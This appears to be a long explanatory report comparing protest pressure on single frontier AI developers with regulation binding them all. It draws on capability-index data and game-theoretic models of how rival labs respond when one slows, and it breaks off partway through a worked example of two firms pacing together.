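# Pressing one frontier AI developer compared with regulating them all

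## What does it mean to press one AI developer rather than regulate them all?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier, which is the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. The frontier's pace is how fast it rises. People who want a slower pace, or safer work at the same pace, have two broad options. They can press one company to change course through protest, bad publicity, boycotts or appeals to its staff, or they can seek a common rule, a limit or duty that binds every frontier developer at once. One company can slow its own work, but whether the frontier slows too depends on what its rivals do. Most of the argument between the two approaches is about how those rivals would respond.

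### Who is at the frontier, and why they are few

The leading AI developers in late 2026 are three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. By late November 2026, the best public models of OpenAI and Anthropic were level on it at about 174, according to *AI*, a newsletter post comparing the two firms (Parekh, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google is close behind or level, depending on the measure. On the firm Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November to lead at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. With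 Fable one setting below its most expensive, the leaders all tie at 62, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Several other companies are close enough in capability to matter. The table lists a leading model from each of nine developers, with its Capabilities Index score, from the first half of 2026. Their products may have changed since, but the table shows which companies are competing.

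| Developer | Country | Model | Released (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 |
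| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 149.7 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 |

These scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's range for Muse Spark, about 151 to 162, includes the central estimates for both leaders. So there are three frontier developers on a strict reading of "at or near" and perhaps nine on a loose one, and anyone who drafts a law or plans a campaign has to decide which developers count as frontier.

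Cost keeps the number of frontier developers small. The main input is compute, which includes chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this spending is promised for years ahead rather than due in a single year, but few organisations could make such commitments.

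Taking the lead depends on skill in training models as well as money. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure it labels speculative, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its equally speculative figure for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored three points lower. The people who are skilled at training models move among the same few employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race, had previously worked at OpenAI.

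The usual explanation for why these companies race is that the first to arrive profits most, while everyone shares the danger of haste. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model in which each lab collects the full commercial gain from speed but counts only its own part of the added risk of catastrophe. Investors also push for speed, since they have already paid for growth. The companies' release schedules look like a race too. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that date. This count measures commercial rivalry better than the pace of the frontier, because it mixes cheap models for routine work with new flagships.

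### A march and a law

On 11 July 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Financial Express (2026) put the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* put it at over 200. The target (the firm a campaign names) was a different company at each stop, but the demand (the specific change a campaign asks of its target) was the same. The marchers wanted each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. This is called a conditional pause. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explained that he came because the march had an objective that companies could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a march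 against AI in general. The companies could also refuse, and would risk only their reputation, staff morale or customers by doing so.

California's frontier AI law, which State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, rather than to a named company. Those developers have to comply whether or not anyone protests outside their offices.

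In practice, the two approaches differ in degree. Only a handful of firms train models large enough to meet such a threshold, so a general law about frontier AI comes close to regulating a list of named companies. Campaigns also seldom target only one company. The July march had three targets, and an earlier one in March began at Anthropic and went on to OpenAI and xAI, according to Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026). A 2025 hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office came closer to pressing a single developer.

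Campaigners and legislators also borrow each other's methods. On 20 October 2026 about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office to call for action from Congress, as KQED reported in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lead sponsors of the laws in New York, Illinois and California had called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves and let third parties verify it. They gave as their reason that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but added that the framework would not replace legislation.

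The two routes differ in whether rivals are free to continue. If one developer slows or stops while the others may carry on, its restraint is unilateral, even if protesters or press coverage forced it. Under a common rule, no frontier developer is free to continue. The conditional pause falls somewhere between the two, because campaigners put the demand to companies one at a time, but no company has to slow until all of them do.

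### Disclosure, practice and pace

Campaigns that press AI companies have different goals, and these matter more than tactics in judging whether a campaign succeeded. A campaign may want a company to disclose more, such as test results, accidents, or the name of the person who can halt a training run. It may want the company to change how it tests its models or secures them against theft, misuse and escape. Or it may want the company to build more slowly.

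Disclosure is the easiest demand for a company to grant, and Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their proposal around that fact. They ask every laboratory to publish who can stop a system, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. They chose publication as the first step because one laboratory can take it alone, within a week, without revealing what its models can do or slowing down at all. A company could therefore meet the whole demand and still train its next model on schedule.

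Changes in practice are more burdensome, but they too can leave a developer's release schedule unchanged. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity danger under its own safety framework. It released the model on 17 November 2026 with tighter safeguards, which by its own account block some legitimate security work, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Both companies accepted some inconvenience to customers, but neither arrangement limits how soon the next model arrives.

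Such measures may still make the world safer, and Gan's model illustrates how much. It assumes a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so its figures show how a mechanism works and are not estimates of the actual risk. If every lab in the model raises the share of its compute that goes to safety research from 5 to 25 percent and keeps racing, the chance falls to 53.6 percent. If all the labs instead limit their research on stronger models to the speed that is best for them as a group, it falls to 4.1 percent. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Because the accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, each signatory still gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

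The pace of AI development is hard to change even inside one company. In Gan's calibration, a lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, extends this only to about 22 months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing and the slower lab has more of them when it reaches each later stage. A campaign that won such a large concession, and could prove it, would have delayed one company by about four months.

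If a campaign gets a company to publish something, that is weak evidence that it could get the company to slow down, because publishing is a small concession and the company had good reason to choose it over a large one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reply that small steps lead to larger ones. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. That is a fair point about how institutions begin, but they looked at mechanisms that took hold, so we can't tell from their list how many first steps led nowhere.

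A developer can call for slower progress without changing its own pace. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of frontier capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models. The releases don't prove that the September statements were empty, since the models might have come sooner without them. But they show why a statement about pace can't replace a measurement of it.

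### Where the two sides disagree

Those who favour pressing the leaders begin with how few there are. A handful of executives decide how fast the most capable models improve, their offices are close enough to march between in a day, and several of them have already accepted the campaigners' premise. Asked in January whether he would support a collective pause, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, says it expects the company would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Legislation looks slow and easy to undo, while a company can change course in an afternoon. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI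 Act, and that an industry-backed network of political funds had started with more than $100 million. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded "It is their company. They could just stop" when more than a thousand AI company employees and executives asked Washington in July for a means of slowing down, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

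People who favor pressing one developer also hope for spillover, where pressure on one company leads others to change too. If the leading developer accepts a safeguard, its rivals may have to explain why they haven't.

The case against pressing one developer is that rivals take up the work, customers or lead that a restrained company gives up. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company slowing alone would cede ground to less cautious competitors, and that the labs therefore want a neutral body to hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing together but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others choose. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US also objects on moral grounds to sorting companies into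 good and bad ones when all of them are in the same race.

The companies have an interest in this argument, since it excuses them from acting first, but simple arithmetic supports a good part of it. If the leading developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for good, and the rival carries on at the leader's former speed, the frontier stands still for three months until the rival catches up. It then advances as before, so every later milestone arrives three months late, even if the leader never restarts. If two developers are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November, stopping one of them causes almost no delay.

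But the sum assumes that rivals don't react. They could speed up by gaining the customers and researchers the leader loses, or slow down because they have less to catch up to. In Gan's baseline, they slow down partially, but one lab's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule. Whether rivals speed up or slow down, and by how much, depends on how the model divides the commercial prize.

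A law can have the same problem. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and the question applies equally to an American statute, which would leave Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai free to continue. A rule is common in the relevant sense only if it also binds those companies.

The campaigners outside the companies mostly know that one developer can't stop the race alone. "The problem is they can't stop the race, unless other people stop," Michaël Trazzi, who organised the July march, told the crowd. He and the legislators who wrote to the labs want much the same outcome. People in this debate disagree about how much of a leader's restraint its rivals would cancel out, how quickly, and whether a rule that binds every developer can arrive before the leader's slowdown stops being useful.

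## How much does the frontier depend on any one developer?

The frontier depends on a developer to the extent that other companies would have taken longer to reach it without that developer. A rough way to estimate this delay is to remove one company's models from the historical record and count the days until a rival matched each capability level that the company reached first. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a scale for this count that covers models from different companies and years.

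### How the index works

Developers and researchers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because it is too hard for earlier models and becomes too easy to separate later ones. Epoch AI therefore fits a single statistical model to results from more than 50 benchmarks. The fit estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so models that took different tests get comparable scores. The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, developers and benchmark makers. An AI model needs results from at least four benchmarks to get a score.

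The scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These values are arbitrary, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15 percent more capable. Differences between scores are easier to understand as time. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. At the faster rate, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

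The margins of error are wider than that. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 spans as much as five and a half months of progress. Epoch AI also refits the index when new results arrive, which shifts old scores slightly.

### Seventeen leading models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, held the top score for 352 days. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 17 models held the lead between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

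The lead changed hands between companies much less often. Epoch AI's later table, with data up to 1 September 2026, also has 17 leading models after GPT-4. Nine of them took the lead from a different company's model, and in the other eight cases OpenAI replaced its own model. All nine changes of company were to or from OpenAI, because Google and Anthropic never took the lead directly from each other. Between 12 September 2024 and 1 September 2026, an OpenAI model had the top score on about five of every six days.

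The seven-week median is a poor guide to how quickly rivals could replace OpenAI. GPT-5 led for 61 days before OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. No other company's model passed GPT-5 for another six weeks.

### Deleting one company

Removing OpenAI's models from the data leaves a gap between each OpenAI record and the first higher score from another company. For GPT-4, the gap was 352 days. From o1 (17 December 2024) to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 98 days, or 104 in the September table, which dates the Google model six days later. The gap was 103 days from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro, and 47 days from GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026) to Claude Fable 5.

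Counting only record-setting models gives an upper bound on how long the frontier would be delayed without OpenAI, assuming rivals' own progress would have been the same. The count leaves out any rival model that passed an older OpenAI model after OpenAI had released a better one. For example, after OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the next record-setting model from another company was Gemini 2.5 Pro, 200 days later. But DeepSeek-R1 had already passed o1-mini after 130 days, and it set no record because o1 was out by then.

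Epoch AI's September table also lists models that set no record, so we can correct for this. The correction doesn't change the waits for o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Across all ten OpenAI models that set records from September 2024 onwards, the wait ranges from 42 to 216 days, with a median of 108. Each wait starts on the day OpenAI released the model, when its lead was greatest, so the lag on an average day was shorter.

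Individual waits are fragile, because some turn on a fraction of a point:

- OpenAI's o3, of April 2025, has the longest wait, 216 days. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of it after 84 days, and the two models tie in Epoch AI's earlier table.
- GPT-5.2 Pro, of December 2025, waited 126 days in the September table. In the earlier table, Claude Opus 4.6 passes it after 56.
- Claude Fable 5 passes GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September table, and falls 0.3 points short of it in the earlier one.

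The general pattern of a few weeks to several months survives these revisions better than any single number.

The same exercise gives very different results for Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days before o3 passed it, and Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models did. Anthropic set no record between September 2024 and the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so deleting Anthropic alone would not have changed the measured frontier during those almost 21 months. Anthropic may still have influenced the frontier in that period, since its rivals had a strong competitor to beat and could study its products.

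### What followers learn from leaders

The deletion exercise assumes that rivals would have done the same work at the same speed if OpenAI had never existed. That is doubtful, because followers learn from leaders. They read the methods leaders publish, hire their staff, and can train their own models on a stronger model's answers. Once one company has shown that an approach works, others can also invest in it with much less risk.

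Reasoning models are a good example. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own by the end of February 2025. We can't tell from the dates how much these rivals learned from OpenAI and how much was work already under way. But suppose OpenAI's absence had delayed the frontier's speed-up from 6 points a year to 14 by six months. The frontier would then have been 4 points lower from then on, which is about three and a half months of progress at the faster rate. Counting the days until a rival matched o1 misses this kind of delay, because the rival may have used an idea from OpenAI.

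Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has a simple model of how learning affects the time a follower needs to catch up. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is how far it is behind the leader, and δ is the fraction of that gap it closes each month by learning. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to learn. The last stretch depends almost entirely on the follower's own research. It draws level after

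T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and u is the ratio of what the follower was gaining by learning from the leader to what it was gaining from its own research. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. This is 1 if the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it rises without limit as u increases. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its measured lead if the follower was learning from it.

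In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) takes the formula's inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan reports that the group puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. With a six-month lead, the formula implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. After a halt, the follower would close about 70 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

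These figures are judgments, and they concern countries. There are two reasons to think that learning matters less among the top three companies. The first is compute. In Gan's scenario, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. If the follower starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is less than the six-month lag because compute keeps growing and better models speed up research. OpenAI and Anthropic have made compute commitments of similar size, so they resemble this case more than the original one. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, although in an essay that urges democracies to protect their lead in compute.

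The second reason is that followers have overtaken OpenAI. In Gan's model, a follower can never pass a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because the follower has nothing left to learn from the leader once it catches up. Yet Google and Anthropic models took the top score from OpenAI five times between February 2024 and June 2026, while OpenAI was still releasing new models. A company that depended on OpenAI for 80 percent of its progress couldn't have done that. Staggered release dates may explain part of it, since a company one month behind can briefly lead by releasing between its rival's launches, but they are a less convincing explanation for a company six months behind.

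By the same formula, if followers got a fifth of their progress from OpenAI, a halt would have lengthened the median wait from 108 days to about 120. The wait would have been 150 days if they got half their progress from OpenAI, and about seven months if they got four fifths. The lower figures are more plausible for Google and Anthropic, which could also have kept learning from each other.

How much followers learn from the leader also determines what happens when the leader slows down without stopping. If followers depend heavily on the leader, their progress slows too, and the leader's new pace becomes the frontier's pace. In Gan's calibration, the leader can cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to just under 1 percent and still stay ahead. If followers rely on their own research, they soon pass the leader and the frontier keeps advancing. Both results assume that followers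 keep working at full speed, even if they have commercial reasons to slow down.

### Open models and unreleased ones

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall these copies, so the AI available would remain at least as capable as the best open-weight models even if every company that keeps its weights private stopped work.

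The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. These figures don't quite match, since 8 points at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. Individual models don't settle which is right. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 in June 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level. Four to seven months is a reasonable range. In late October 2026 the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* still gave the lag as about four months, but was repeating Epoch AI's estimate.

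Capabilities also spread to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. So a campaign that stops a company today does not affect the spread of what that company has already released, and can only delay capabilities that nobody has reached yet. Developers feel pressure from competitors catching up. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without them. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

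All these lags are between models that outsiders can test, but companies finish models before releasing them, sometimes long before. Epoch AI dates the first publication of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If the December version was as capable as the released one, OpenAI's lead over Google at that level was about 11 months, not seven. The waits above are therefore upper bounds only for the public frontier, and the delay could be longer if unreleased models are included.

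Hidden progress at a rival has the opposite effect. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and partners were already using it to find software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's index has no score for the early version of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have matched GPT-5.5 Pro well before Claude Fable 5 came out in June. The 47-day wait would then be an overestimate. Google DeepMind's unreleased mathematics system of May 2026 has no score either.

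### Deleting two or three companies

Removing more companies from the record lengthens the delay, but not evenly. The table shows the delay in days for five OpenAI levels, using the scores and dates in Epoch AI's September table.

| OpenAI model | Released | Without OpenAI | Without OpenAI and Google | Without OpenAI and Anthropic | Without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 104 | 156 | 104 | 204 |
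| o3 | April 2025 | 216 | 222 | 216 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 103 | 182 | 103 | 194 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 126 | 126 | 217 | 217 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 47 | 47 | over 130 | over 130 |

Removing a second company delays the frontier further only if that company would have been the next to reach it. In 2025 the next company was usually Google, so removing Anthropic as well made no difference, but by 2026 it was Anthropic, and removing Google had no effect. Restraining a second company can therefore add several months of delay or none, and the company that matters changed within a year.

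Without all three, the first four levels would have been reached between six and a half and nine and a half months later. xAI would have been first to reach the levels of o1 and GPT-5, and Moonshot those of o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro. No company outside the three had matched GPT-5.5 Pro by 1 September 2026, so the full length of that delay is unknown. Removing every American developer, not just the three leaders, adds at most seven weeks to any of the first four delays, because Chinese companies were close behind xAI and Meta.

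The assumption that rivals' progress stays the same is weakest here. Without OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still learn from each other, but if all three were gone, xAI and Moonshot would have no stronger developer to learn from. Nobody has measured how much of their progress comes from the leaders, but if it is between half and four fifths, the waits lengthen to between nine and nineteen months under Gan's formula.

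For a single leader, a fair estimate of the delay is three to five months if the leader is as far ahead as OpenAI was for most of 2025, and close to zero if a rival is level with it, as in November 2026.

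## If one developer slows down, what do its rivals have reason to do?

The discussion of delays above assumes that rivals carry on as before when one developer stops. Their actual response would depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Researchers study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the more a team values finishing first, the more safety it gives up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that teams in this model also take more risk when they know more about a rival's progress. Each team chooses only once, though, so none can slow down and see whether the others follow. Two papers from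 the autumn of 2026 directly examine what happens when one developer holds back, and reach different conclusions.

### Why a racing lab gives up so little speed

Gan's model has three identical labs that start at the same point and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. Each lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and chooses once, for the whole race, how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

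The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes. It is higher when a lab's models are more capable and when the lab is improving them quickly, and lower when the lab knows more about safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. Delay reduces the danger in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing from that research, a slower lab would spend more months exposed to the same risks.

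If no catastrophe occurs, each lab gets a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive an early arrival is. In the baseline κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Only the differences between arrival dates matter, so nobody's odds would change if every lab arrived a month earlier.

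Now consider one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, falls if every lab takes a month longer. Under a common rule the labs get the full benefit V, and the only cost is that their profits arrive a month later. With a discount rate of r per month, they should accept the delay when

V ≥ r

A lab that delays alone lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, where N is the number of labs, because only its own part of the danger shrinks. It pays the same r for later profits and also loses some of its chance at the prize. That loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. So the lab accepts the delay when V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

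V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the baseline there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month and the prize is half of the total at stake. A racing lab's hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that would cut cumulative hazard by less than 0.083, while a common rule would accept a month that cut it by as little as 0.0025.

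The rule that is best for the labs jointly would cut capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthen development from 18 to 69 months, and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

Gan assumes the 50 percent figure and then solves for the κ that would make labs choose it. The model therefore can't show that labs race, only how strong an incentive the prize must give them if they do.

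### One lab stops and two carry on

Suppose pressure makes one of the three labs cut its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level the common rule would have set. Each rival's chance of winning the prize then rises from one in three to nearly one in two, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, each rival's hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 percent a month, and it cuts its capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute.

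To see what this does to the pace, we can put the rivals' new share into the paper's formula for arrival dates. With the baseline numbers, the formula reduces to

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research and T is the number of months to the end of the period. At 35 percent, T is about 20. The table gives this and two milder cases. The research shares and risks are Gan's results, and the months are arithmetic from the formula.

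| Restrained lab's research | Rivals' research | Rivals finish after | Risk with one lab restrained | All labs finish after, under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 69 months | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 33 months | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 28 months | 52% |

Nearly stopping one developer delays the frontier by about two months. A count of days in the historical record gave almost no delay when rivals are level with the developer that stops. The rivals' own caution adds a little to that delay. A common rule holding every developer to the same research share would add 51 months.

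The risk falls by more than a two-month delay would suggest, mostly because Gan treats the industry's danger as the average of the three labs' dangers, so a lab that nearly stops removes almost a third of it. Even if the rivals hadn't reacted, the same formula would put the risk at about 61 percent, a fall of 14 points. The rivals' slowing accounts for only the other four points. If the danger really comes from the most capable model in existence, whichever lab built it, most of the 14 points would disappear.

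The rivals' response also depends on how much of the danger each counts as its own. In the table, each remaining lab still carries a third of the original danger. Gan solves another version with two labs, each carrying half of it. Those labs put just 11 percent of compute into research and take nearly 28 months, with a 53 percent risk. One lab's exit could therefore delay the frontier by two months if the danger it was adding disappears, or by almost ten if that danger passes to the remaining labs.

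The common rule in the table is also extreme, since a legislature is unlikely to hold every lab to 0.06 percent of its compute for more than five years. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best version reduces risk by 28 points, to 47 percent. One lab's near-total stop reduces risk by 18 points, about two thirds as much, but delays arrival by only two months. Even this weaker common rule is therefore much better at slowing the pace, but how the two compare on risk depends on whether the danger really divides evenly among the labs.

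### When rivals would speed up instead

A rival's reaction can also go the other way. When one lab holds back a little from a level start, each rival's chance of winning rises. This gives a rival a reason to speed up, because its odds are now closer to even and an extra month of speed raises its chance of winning by more. But the rival also expects to be worth more at the end, and would lose more in a catastrophe. Gan shows that the rival speeds up if the prize Π is less than N(N − 2) times the stake B, and slows down if the prize is larger.

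With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. It is 3 with three labs, 8 with four and 15 with five. The baseline prize is exactly three times the stake, so three labs are on the boundary. Their rivals don't respond to a small cut by one lab and slow only if the cut is large, like those in the table. With a fourth lab and the same prize, rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up if they had compute to spare. In the calibration they don't, because four labs already race at the 95 percent maximum. The number of frontier developers ranges from three to perhaps nine depending on the definition, so we can't be confident even about the direction of the response.

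The results also depend on how dangerous full speed is. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, taken from a worked example. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is seven times the common rule's hurdle rather than 33 times. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. Restraining one lab also reduces the risk by less. If the danger divides equally and rivals don't react, stopping one of three labs would lower the risk from 25 to between 18 and 19 percent.

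The calibration breaks down if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. Impatience for profit alone would then push labs past the 50 percent research share, even with no prize to compete for. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. In this model, an executive who privately shares the median researcher's view has little reason to give up any speed.

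The model also leaves out two interactions between labs. Its labs don't learn from each other, unlike the followers in the catch-up formula, and including this learning would make one lab's restraint look more effective. They also don't earn revenue along the way, so customers who leave a restrained lab can't help fund its rivals' next data centre. Including revenue would make one lab's restraint look less effective. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

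The most important limit of Gan's model is that every lab chooses its research share only once. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down together wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. That follows if the other labs can't respond to a breach. In reality, a lab that sees a rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of this may be enough to deter the rival from breaking the pledge.

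### Two firms that can respond to each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for such responses. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change their speed at any moment, choosing anything from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a steady speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a catastrophe can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The risk at any moment stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

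A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They could pace, which means that both advance at speed g and stay at the threshold. Their profits would then grow at g(α − β) with no risk, and each dollar of current profit flow would be worth

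1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race instead, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the danger mounts as the firms leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh express that mounting danger as a single number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. Each dollar of current profit flow is then worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

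Pacing is at least as good as racing when its denominator is no larger. Cancelling r from both sides and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by advancing at g rather than at full speed. So joint pacing is worthwhile when the danger it avoids is at least as large as that lost growth.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and λ = 0.9. The cutoff is 0.5, so the condition holds easily. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345. Both firms would be 16 percent better off if they paced.

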